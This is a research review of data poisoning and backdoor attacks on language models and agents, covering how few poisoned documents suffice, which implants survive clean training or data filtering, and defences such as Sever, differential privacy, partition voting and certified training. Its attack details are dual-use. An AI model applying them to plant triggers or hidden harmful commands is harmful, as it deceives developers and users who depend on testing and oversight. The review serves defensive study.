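Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means more poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500, placed at random positions in the training set. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

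The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect changed little even though the share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

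The study tested only three poisoned-document counts, so it doesn't give the exact minimum for any model. The minimum could have varied between 100 and 250 as model size increased. Two findings support a near-constant number: one count worked for every model size, and models of different sizes began to respond to the trigger after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, but the attack needed more of them when each poisoned batch contained a higher proportion. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of update steps on poisoned data,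 and denser batches spread the same number of examples over fewer steps.

In fine-tuning, they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted the success rate with the formula

$$\text{success} \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\,m}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a hundredfold increase from 1,000 examples raises the number needed for a given success rate by only about three. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it is unsafe to extend this one to much larger datasets.

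The learning rate mattered far more. In an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Smaller updates slow the poisoning of a language model, as they do with simpler online learners.

Later training on clean data weakened the behaviours. Further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the language switching. When all the poisoned examples came first in fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost zero. Examples that directly contradicted the behaviour worked faster. Between 50 and 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but did not remove it.

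### An agent that runs commands

The gibberish test took place straight after pretraining, but developers normally train a model much further before release. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives that training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The three stages were fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a particular harmful command when a trigger appeared.

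The largest model's headline success rate of about 92% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the command. The paper's appendix also gives the rate for single answers. The next table shows both rates after all the clean training, averaged over three runs, for the more effective of the two kinds of poison the researchers tested.

| Model | Trigger in the user's own request: any of 32 answers | Same trigger: single answer | Trigger planted in other text: any of 32 answers | Same trigger: single answer |
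|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-answer measure because an attacker may get many attempts and need only one to work. The single-answer rate better indicates what happens on one request. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three runs. By either measure, the attack is serious when the trigger is a kind of text that can occur in ordinary requests, but it is much weaker when the attacker has to plant a rare string where the agent will read it.

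The test checked whether answers contained the command but did not run it. An AI model judged a sample of the successful answers and found that nearly all the commands would have worked. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command and did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

Judging by the document counts that Hu and colleagues give for lower rates, poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish experiments. They also tested smaller amounts, mostly with the planted trigger and with one run per setting. For the 4-billion-parameter model, success on the 32-answer measure fell from 20.0% with the full amount to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The abstract's claim that the attack still works at a rate of 0.0005% is based on that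 1.4%, which corresponds to 0.07% of single answers. With 250 documents, all five runs ended at 0%.

These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour before any clean post-training and suggested that more complex behaviours might need more data. But 250 documents is not a general estimate of how much data a backdoor requires.

Larger models were more vulnerable in the main experiment, where every model was trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text. The trend was less clear in the smaller runs. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the planted trigger, the attack's success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, although the larger models were trained on more clean text. Each result comes from a single run, so much of the variation may be chance.

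### Outputs that are easier to implant

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of poison fixed and varied what the attacker wanted the model to write. They fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attack used no special trigger. The attacker wanted the model to mention a chosen year, animal, place or person on one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and to behave normally on other tasks.

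In the main test, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% in at least one of the 16 settings tested for each model. Unwanted mentions on other tasks averaged about 0.5%, though two models averaged more than 1%.

Repetition within the poisoned examples made the largest difference. When each example mentioned the chosen item five times instead of once, the success rate for a fixed item rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. Success also varied with the kind of content. When the attacker would accept any item from a category and each example contained five mentions, the rate was 77.9% for years, 59.4% for places and 51.4% for animals, but only 12.7% for people's names. The models learned the general category of years, producing 39 different years on average after training on poison that contained seven. With names, they mostly repeated two or three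 from the poison. A single fixed name was much easier to implant, with a success rate of 50.4%.

Longer outputs were harder to influence. For a fixed item mentioned once, success fell from 33.7% with answers of about 100 words to 11.4% with answers of about 1,000. Success was also lower on tasks where the request contained more material, averaging 38.8% for poems based on short titles but 22.0% and 12.3% for two story-writing tasks with longer inputs. Sun and colleagues suggest that a detailed request leaves less room for added content.

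Model size made almost no difference once the other factors were accounted for. This differs from the trend in agents, but the two studies measure different things. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models that already wrote well and tested them without further clean training, while Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch and tested how much of the poisoning's effect remained after several stages of clean training.

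Average success was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but 4.7% when the researchers trained all the weights. They attribute the lower rate to the poison's influence being spread across more parameters. However, they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA, and Souly and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduce the amount of poison needed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from LoRA itself.

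### Preferences that survive filtering

A broad preference can be harder to find in training data than an unusual word. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on up to 52,000 short answers to everyday instructions. Each dataset was meant to make the model favour one of four arbitrarily chosen targets: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers then asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean versions of the data almost never named it.

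The researchers tried 11 defences that inspect or change the training data. The strongest had information that no real defender would have. One of these was an AI filter that was told the target and how the attack worked. Another defence had a model rewrite every answer. The next table shows how often the trained model named the target under these two defences and under a control that removed 10% of the examples at random.

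| Model and target | Random removal | Informed AI filter | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
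| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The AI filter lowered the average from 58% to 51%, and rewriting lowered it to 36%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which is fair for the filter, but rewriting helped considerably and more than halved the rate in four of the eight cases. Another defence, a classifier trained on examples of the poison, eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini but left the other three preferences in place.

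None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged similar proportions of clean data. When given the same kind of information about two earlier attacks, the AI filter caught every poisoned example in their datasets, so it was not simply a weak filter.

The attack's strength was hard to predict. In a further test on datasets of 20,000 examples, the preference for Reagan appeared in 96% of answers from one model and 6% from another. The main datasets contained no clean examples. An attacker could create this situation by supplying a whole dataset, but not by adding a few examples to a larger collection.

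To see what happens with less poison, Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples in datasets of 5,000 and 10,000. With 40% of each dataset poisoned, the 2,000 poisoned examples in the smaller one worked as well as the 4,000 in the larger one. They conclude that the share of poisoned examples matters here, in contrast to the results of Souly and colleagues. They tested this on one model and one target.

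### Corrupted steering vectors

With steering vectors, the role of the share follows directly from the arithmetic. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, one showing a trait and one not. They run both through the model and record the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}$$

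Here $\bar a_{+}$ is the average activation for answers with the trait and $\bar a_{-}$ is the average for answers without it. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. If a share $\lambda$ of the pairs is corrupted, the expected result is

$$v' = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda\,u$$

where $u$ is the vector that the corrupted pairs would give on their own. The number of pairs doesn't appear in this formula.

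*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of corruption on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The tests covered six traits, including power-seeking and a focus on short-term reward, with 800 training pairs for each trait. Steering mostly kept working with up to 10–20% corruption, but the effects of corruption grew quickly after that.

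Random text did the least harm. It has no consistent direction, so $u$ is close to zero and the steering vector mainly gets shorter. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses its contribution, so $u=-v$ and the vector shrinks to $(1-2\lambda)v$. It should keep 60% of its length with 20% of labels swapped, and 20% of its length with 40% swapped. Consistent with this, mislabelling changed the measured vector's length much more than its direction. A developer could largely compensate by adding a larger multiple of the vector.

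Coordinated corruption, in which the bad pairs all represent another trait, had the strongest effect because it also turns the vector. If the two traits' vectors are equally long and have a cosine of −0.67, the value for one pair of traits in the study, the formula shows that 30% corruption cuts the vector to about 55% of its length and turns it by about 24 degrees towards the other trait. In the smallest model, this kind of corruption weakened the intended trait and strengthened the injected one, but in the two larger models it did not always strengthen the injected trait.

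As a defence, Anderson and colleagues replaced the ordinary average with Lee and Valiant's robust average, which gives less weight to activations far from the centre of the data. This made little difference on clean datasets. With up to 30% random corruption, the robust average performed as well as an average over the clean pairs alone, and it performed nearly as well with mislabelled pairs.

The defence was unreliable when the injected trait resembled the intended one. In one case, it gave less weight to the clean activations and moved the vector further towards the injected trait. Most of the other robust averages tested hardly helped. These methods usually assume many more examples than dimensions, but the activations have thousands of dimensions. Increasing the training set to 8,068 pairs made the results less variable but left the effect of a given percentage of corruption about the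 same, as the formula predicts.

### A fixed count or a required share

Testing whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data requires changing one while holding the other constant. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that varied both. The attack was meant to make a 4-billion-parameter agent secretly call a software tool. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but the backdoor became common from about 1,000. Adding clean examples didn't prevent it, though their number varied only fourfold. The clean examples mainly helped confine the behaviour to prompts with the trigger.

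Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present. The model never did so when trained on the poisoned examples alone. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never without it. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

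Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the task contributes $a$ to the trait and the trigger contributes $b$. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so fitting these examples only requires $a+b$ to be large, and regularisation favours putting most of it on $a$. Clean examples of the same task contain neither the trigger nor the trait, so they push $a$ towards zero, and $b$ must then account for the trait in the poisoned examples. The test questions were unrelated to the training task, so only $b$ could affect the answers.

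The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, and unrelated instructions weakened the effect. The number of poisoned examples also mattered. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples with enough clean data produced the trait in 77% of answers, while 100 in a dataset of the same total size produced it in 8%. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, every poisoned dataset contained as many refusals without the trigger as poisoned examples with it. Those experiments therefore always included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues found necessary, which may be one reason extra clean data made so little difference.

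Other outcomes get steadily worse as the poison share rises. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes further pretraining of models on false versions of facts that they already knew. More poison made false answers more common at every model size, but the rate passed 55% only when poison made up at least 90% of the new data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general quality instead of a chosen behaviour. In their runs, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text followed a power law,

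$$\Delta \approx C\,\lambda^{a}$$

where $\lambda$ is the poison share and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. They prove that $a$ should normally be 2 if the loss changes smoothly and training reaches a well-defined minimum. Poison then moves the parameters in proportion to its share, and near the minimum the clean loss grows with the square of that movement. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, which suggests that real pretraining breaks at least one of these conditions.

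| Study | Intended or measured effect | What varied | What stayed constant | What the effect followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | Clean text and model size | Number of poisoned documents | Count |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call | Clean and poisoned examples | Model | Count, above a minimum |
| Clarke and colleagues | Trait after a trigger | Clean examples | Number of poisoned examples | Grew with clean data |
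| Draganov and colleagues | General preference | Size of dataset | Poison share | Share |
| Anderson and colleagues | Direction of a steering vector | Corrupted share and size of dataset | Method of averaging | Share |
| Halder and colleagues | Quality on clean text | Poison share | Total text in each comparison | Share or count |
| Hu and colleagues, main experiment | Harmful command | Model size | Count and share | Not separated |
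| Sun and colleagues, main experiment | Chosen content | Type of content and model | Count and share | Not separated |

A likely explanation for the difference is that clean data contradict some targets more often than others, though this is an inference that no study in the table tests directly. The reachability threshold for a set of parameters is high when the clean data pull strongly away from them. A backdoor changes the model's response only to inputs that clean data almost never contain, so clean examples do little to counteract it and the required share of poisoned data should be close to zero. The model still has to learn the behaviour, which takes a certain number of updates.

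A toy learner shows how this could produce a fixed count. Give it one weight $w$ for a trigger that occurs only in poisoned examples, start the weight at zero, and let the learner see each example once. A poisoned example changes the weight by

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{1+e^{w}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A clean example doesn't contain the trigger and leaves the weight unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 poisoned examples raise the weight to about 2.2, and the learner then gives the attacker's answer a probability of 90%. The result is the same with 10,000 clean examples or 10 million.

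In the detector with a moving centre, by contrast, every clean point pulls the centre back, so only a larger share of poison moves it further. A general preference may lie between these two cases. Because it has no trigger, the weights that produce it also affect ordinary answers, so clean examples can counteract it even if they never mention the target. Facts the model already knows are also harder to change, because both its earlier learning and any clean text that repeats them counteract the poison.

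The toy learner leaves out how clean training can weaken a real backdoor. A language model has no separate weight for each trigger, so updates on other text gradually alter what it has learned about a trigger. This would explain why the behaviours faded under clean training, and why it took far more than 250 poisoned documents to backdoor an agent that went through several clean stages.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a model with a single artificial neuron and finds that the trigger strength an attack needs depends weakly on the poison share $\lambda$, rather than not at all. If the neuron can't learn new features, the required strength grows as $\lambda^{-1/2}$ when $\lambda$ falls. If it can, the strength grows only as $\lambda^{-1/4}$, so cutting the share by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 10 times as strong instead of 100 times. The paper offers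 this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned samples needed to attack large models. By its formula, however, a trigger of fixed strength would eventually fail if the clean data kept growing and the number of poisoned samples didn't, and the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters.

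## Defences and certified limits

A developer can restrict a poisoning attack when data arrive, when each example changes the model, when training combines the examples, or after training. By 2022, Cinà and colleagues had sorted more than 70 defences for image models into six families.

Most of these defences have only been shown to reduce the damage from particular attacks, and a new attack may defeat them. A few come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a certain amount of harm. A certificate covers attacks not yet invented, but only while its assumptions hold.

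| Defence | What it assumes | Main cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and integrity checks | The original data were clean | Loses harmless files that have changed | Files are unaltered |
| Removing outliers | Poison stands out from clean data | Loses unusual clean examples | Limited damage, if clean data vary little |
| Clipping gradients and adding noise | Few poisoned examples | Lower accuracy | A limit on how likely the attack is to succeed |
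| Separate models and a vote | Enough data for many models | Lower accuracy, many models to run | Individual predictions cannot change |
| Bounds on the training process | A known limit on the poison | Bounds too loose for large models | The model stays within known limits |
| Clean training or unlearning | Clean data, or a list of the poisoned examples | More training | Usually nothing |

### Checking where data come from

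Provenance checks establish who supplied the data and whether anyone has changed them since. For web datasets, the simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if they do. The publisher records a hash for every image, and anyone who later downloads the image recomputes the hash and discards the image if the two differ. This stops the buyer of an expired domain from swapping in new images, an attack that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60. The check also discards harmless images, because a website changes an image's hash when it resizes the image.

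A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher saw. It doesn't detect propaganda that was already on the page when the developer collected it. Checking the source of the data also doesn't catch false readings from a compromised sensor, because they come from the expected place.

Models need provenance checks too. Cinà and colleagues point out that many developers fine-tune a model downloaded from an outside source or pay another company to do all the training. Developers can test the finished model's accuracy on separate data, but this is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

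### Removing examples with outlying gradients

A filter that inspects content works only if the poisoned examples look unusual. Most of the answers that Draganov and colleagues used to plant a preference passed a filter that used knowledge of how the attack worked. Sever, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead measures how each example would shift the model's parameters.

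The developer first trains a model on all the data and computes every example's gradient at the result. The next step is to find the direction $v$ in which these gradients vary most. Each example then gets the score

$$s_i = \big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\bar g$ is the average. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains, and can repeat the process. A small amount of poison can move a model far only if its gradients are long and point in similar directions, and this makes them stand out along $v$. Sever's proof limits the total damage if the clean gradients don't vary too much in any direction.

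Lu and colleagues tested the Sever defence against gradient cancelling on MNIST. They also tested poison clipped to the range of pixel values in the clean data. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. For undefended logistic regression at 3% poisoning, the accuracy loss is 22.79 in the table and 22.97 in the paper's main results.

| Model | Poison ratio ε | No defence | Sever | Clipped pixels | Sever and clipped pixels |
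|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 67.01 | 65.01 | 28.99 | 27.89 |
| Three-layer network | 3% | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Three-layer network | 10% | 9.77 | 7.66 | 5.10 | 4.46 |
| Three-layer network | 100% | 12.05 | 10.02 | 6.53 | 6.11 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
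| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

At a ratio of 3%, Sever prevented between 42% and 47% of the loss. At 10%, it prevented only 6% of the loss for logistic regression and about a fifth for the two networks. This may be because a larger amount of poison can meet the cancellation condition with a shorter average gradient, which makes it harder to detect.

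Lu and colleagues' unclipped attack did more harm than the clipped one in all nine rows, even after Sever. They treat clipping as something the attacker might do, since clipped poison loses less of its effect to Sever, but these results give an attacker no reason to clip unless the victim enforces the limit anyway. In seven of the rows, clipping alone reduced the damage by more than Sever alone did.

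The test also gave Sever an advantage by using the poison ratio to set how many examples Sever removed. A real operator would have to guess that ratio, and a wrong guess would either leave poison in the data or remove rare but genuine examples.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was invented to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training data. It does this by limiting how much a single example can affect the result, which also limits a poisoner. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. Let $A$ and $B$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness. For every set $S$ of possible results,

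$$P\big(M(A)\in S\big)\;\le\; e^{\beta}\,P\big(M(B)\in S\big)+\delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the privacy loss, which most papers write as $\epsilon$, and $\delta$ allows for a small chance of failure. The usual method for neural networks clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and then adds random noise to hide what any one example contributed.

If an attacker changes $k$ examples, the inequality applies $k$ times. If we ignore $\delta$, the probability of the result the attacker wants can grow by a factor of at most $e^{k\beta}$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and this result has a probability of 1% without poison. Ten poisoned examples can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 50, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

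The guarantee therefore suits attacks with very little poison. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents in their gibberish experiments, and limiting that many to the same 2.7-fold increase would require a $\beta$ of 0.004. Values of 1 or more are common in practice, and a smaller value requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues add that private training can introduce discriminatory effects and that its guarantees against poisoning are statistical and limited to certain settings.

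Recent work extends such guarantees to backdoors. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) starts from differential privacy, while *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) uses $f$-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

Clipping without noise is less demanding. It prevented most of the sudden collapse in the federated-learning tests by Pang and colleagues, but it does not provide differential privacy on its own.

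### Separate models and a vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, confines each poisoned example to one small model. The developer divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every prediction. The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example, because otherwise adding one example could change the assignments of all the others.

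The proof makes the most pessimistic assumption possible, that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of one model's vote. Moving one vote from the leading label to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. If the leading label has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, then changing $k$ examples cannot alter the prediction as long as

$$V_1 - V_2 \;\ge\; 2k+1$$

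Suppose 3,000 models vote, with 1,900 for the leading label and 700 for the next. The gap is 1,200, so an attacker must change at least 600 examples to alter the result. The operator can calculate this even from data that may already be poisoned. If the training set contains fewer than 600 poisoned examples, the same label would have won without them.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Splitting MNIST's 60,000 training pictures into 3,000 parts would leave each model with only 20. Lu and colleagues tested DPA against gradient cancelling at a poison ratio of 0.8%. The last two columns of the next table are the clean accuracies minus the drops in accuracy they report.

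| Model | Parts | Clean, one model | Clean, DPA | Poisoned, one model | Poisoned, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,200 | 92.35% | 91.33% | 84.10% | 86.65% |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 92.35% | 89.97% | 84.10% | 85.76% |
| Three-layer network | 1,200 | 98.04% | 94.65% | 95.79% | 93.36% |
| Three-layer network | 3,000 | 98.04% | 92.37% | 95.79% | 91.20% |
| Convolutional network | 1,200 | 99.13% | 95.53% | 96.36% | 93.87% |
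| Convolutional network | 3,000 | 99.13% | 93.15% | 96.36% | 91.63% |

DPA reduced the damage from poisoning by 40 to 49%, and Lu and colleagues call it generally effective. But for both neural networks, partitioning the data lowered accuracy more than the attack did. A single poisoned convolutional network was 96.36% accurate, compared with 93.15% for the clean ensemble of 3,000 networks. An operator who feared only this attack, at this ratio, would do better with no defence. The reason to accept the lower accuracy is DPA's guarantee against every other attack of the same size, though it covered only about half of the test images.

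### Voting on words

A language model writes one token at a time, and changing one token changes the context for all later ones. A certificate for a single prediction therefore can't simply be repeated along the sentence. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt the vote to this setting and separate two guarantees: stability, which means the attacker cannot change the text at all, and validity, which means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text, even if harmless wording changes.

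An attacker usually needs more poison to break validity than to change the output. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 50 votes for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. Switching five votes from A to B ties them. To make C win, the attacker must switch 24 votes, 17 from A and 7 from B, which leaves A and B with 33 each and C with 34. If C is the dangerous answer, the guarantee against it is therefore almost five times as strong as the guarantee that the output stays A.

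Ghitu and Wicker could certify an agent's tool calls against attackers who change up to 0.5% of the dataset. In another test, over 90% of outputs kept their validity guarantee for 20 or more tokens against nine changed examples. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, the vote lowered the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

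Running the ensemble for every token is slow, and Ghitu and Wicker call the delay an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantees. The certificate also covers only the data that the developer divides among the models. If the models all start from the same poisoned pretrained model, they may all vote for the same wrong output.

### Bounding every path through training

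Certified training leaves the training method mostly as it is and calculates how far an attacker could push it. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At the start the two are equal, because the attacker can't affect the starting values. For each batch, the method works out the smallest and largest average gradient, $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, that any allowed poison could cause with parameters anywhere between the current limits. It then updates the limits:

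$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L-\eta\,\Delta_U,\qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U-\eta\,\Delta_L$$

Whatever allowed poison the attacker uses, the trained parameters end up within the final limits. For a new input, the method then bounds the model's output over all parameters within those limits. If these bounds show that the model predicts the same label for all of those parameters, no allowed poison can change the prediction.

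An attacker who can insert any example could produce an enormous gradient, so the developer has to clip gradients. If training limits every entry of each example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, then $n$ poisoned examples in a batch of $b$ can add at most $n\kappa/b$ to each entry of the average. With 100 poisoned examples in a batch of 10,000, that is 1% of $\kappa$. The guarantee fails if any batch contains more than $n$ poisoned examples.

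The method usually less than doubles the training time. On a dataset of household electricity use, it gave a useful bound on a small network's error even when the attacker could slightly alter every example. Another test involved fine-tuning the last layer of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Half of the 6,000 scans in each batch showed a rare disease, and their labels could be false. The certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning as long as no more than about 600 of those 3,000 labels could be false.

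To see how tight the limits are, the researchers attacked individual parameters of the electricity model. At every step, the attacker picked 2,000 examples at random and altered their features within the allowed amount to push a chosen quantity, such as the sum of two parameters, as high as possible. The researchers then plotted the path of the two parameters during training and the box that the certificate allowed. The poisoned paths all stayed inside the boxes, as they must if the proof is right, but they also stayed close to the clean path. This suggests that the limits are loose, although a better attack might have gone further.

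The certified limits are probably loose because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose the worst examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The resulting overestimate carries over into the next batch. The limits also grow with the network's width and roughly exponentially with its depth, and they are weak for problems with many classes. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal training.

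DPA gave stronger guarantees than certified training in every comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, but training its 3,000 models took about 20 hours, while certified training took seconds. Certified training can also give guarantees against backdoor attacks by bounding the model's output for all small triggers at once, which DPA's vote cannot do.

### Exact limits for very small models

Sosnin and colleagues measured how loose the limits were for a model small enough to check by brute force. It had ten parameters and 128 training examples, and the attacker could flip one label. The table compares ways of calculating the limits by the total width of the ten parameter ranges.

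| Calculation | Total width | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple intervals, one batch at a time | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation, whole training run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact equations, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact equations, whole training run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Training the model with each possible flip showed that the narrowest limits were exact for each parameter, since at least one flip reached each limit. The simple intervals were therefore about 22 times too wide. Exact equations hardly help when the calculation restarts with every batch, because restarting discards how the parameters depend on one another. Calculating over the whole training run keeps that information but soon becomes unmanageable.

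*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* puts the choice of poison, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem. The solver finds poisoned datasets, each of which is a real attack, while lowering an upper bound on what any attack could achieve. When the strongest attack found matches that bound, the worst possible attack is known exactly.

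This has worked only for linear models with about ten parameters. On 100 artificial training points, the solver found the worst attack within an hour for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, the ceiling was still valid, but the solver could not show that any attack reached it. Older methods gave no useful guarantee in these tests because their lower bound on accuracy was 0%. Even the exact results apply only to one set of starting parameters and one order of the data.

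*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies exact certification for neural networks and voting ensembles when the attacker changes only labels. An earlier method for graph neural networks relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

### Removing poison after training

A developer who suspects that a trained model was poisoned can look for signs of a backdoor, block suspicious inputs or train the model further. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), these defences need access to the model's internal workings and a small set of clean data.

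If the developer knows which examples were poisoned, retraining without them removes their influence completely. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Sosnin and colleagues explain that dividing the data among separate models reduces the computation needed, because only the models that saw the deleted examples need retraining. As with DPA, splitting the data can lower accuracy. For one large model, full retraining may take too much computation, so researchers have developed approximate methods. One estimates how the parameters would change without the deleted examples, using the same kind of formula as Koh and Liang, but it can be inaccurate for neural networks.

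In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget. Poisoned examples may be harder to unlearn than ordinary ones because they are designed to have an unusual effect.

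Defenders can train a model further on clean data without knowing which examples were poisoned, but results conflict on how well this removes backdoors. It almost eliminated a backdoor in fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, but a backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived three stages of further clean training. Hu and colleagues used far more poisoned data, which may explain part of the difference.

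Training on examples that directly contradict the poisoned behaviour works faster than clean training, but developers must know the trigger to write those examples. If they don't know it, they also can't directly measure whether clean training has worked.
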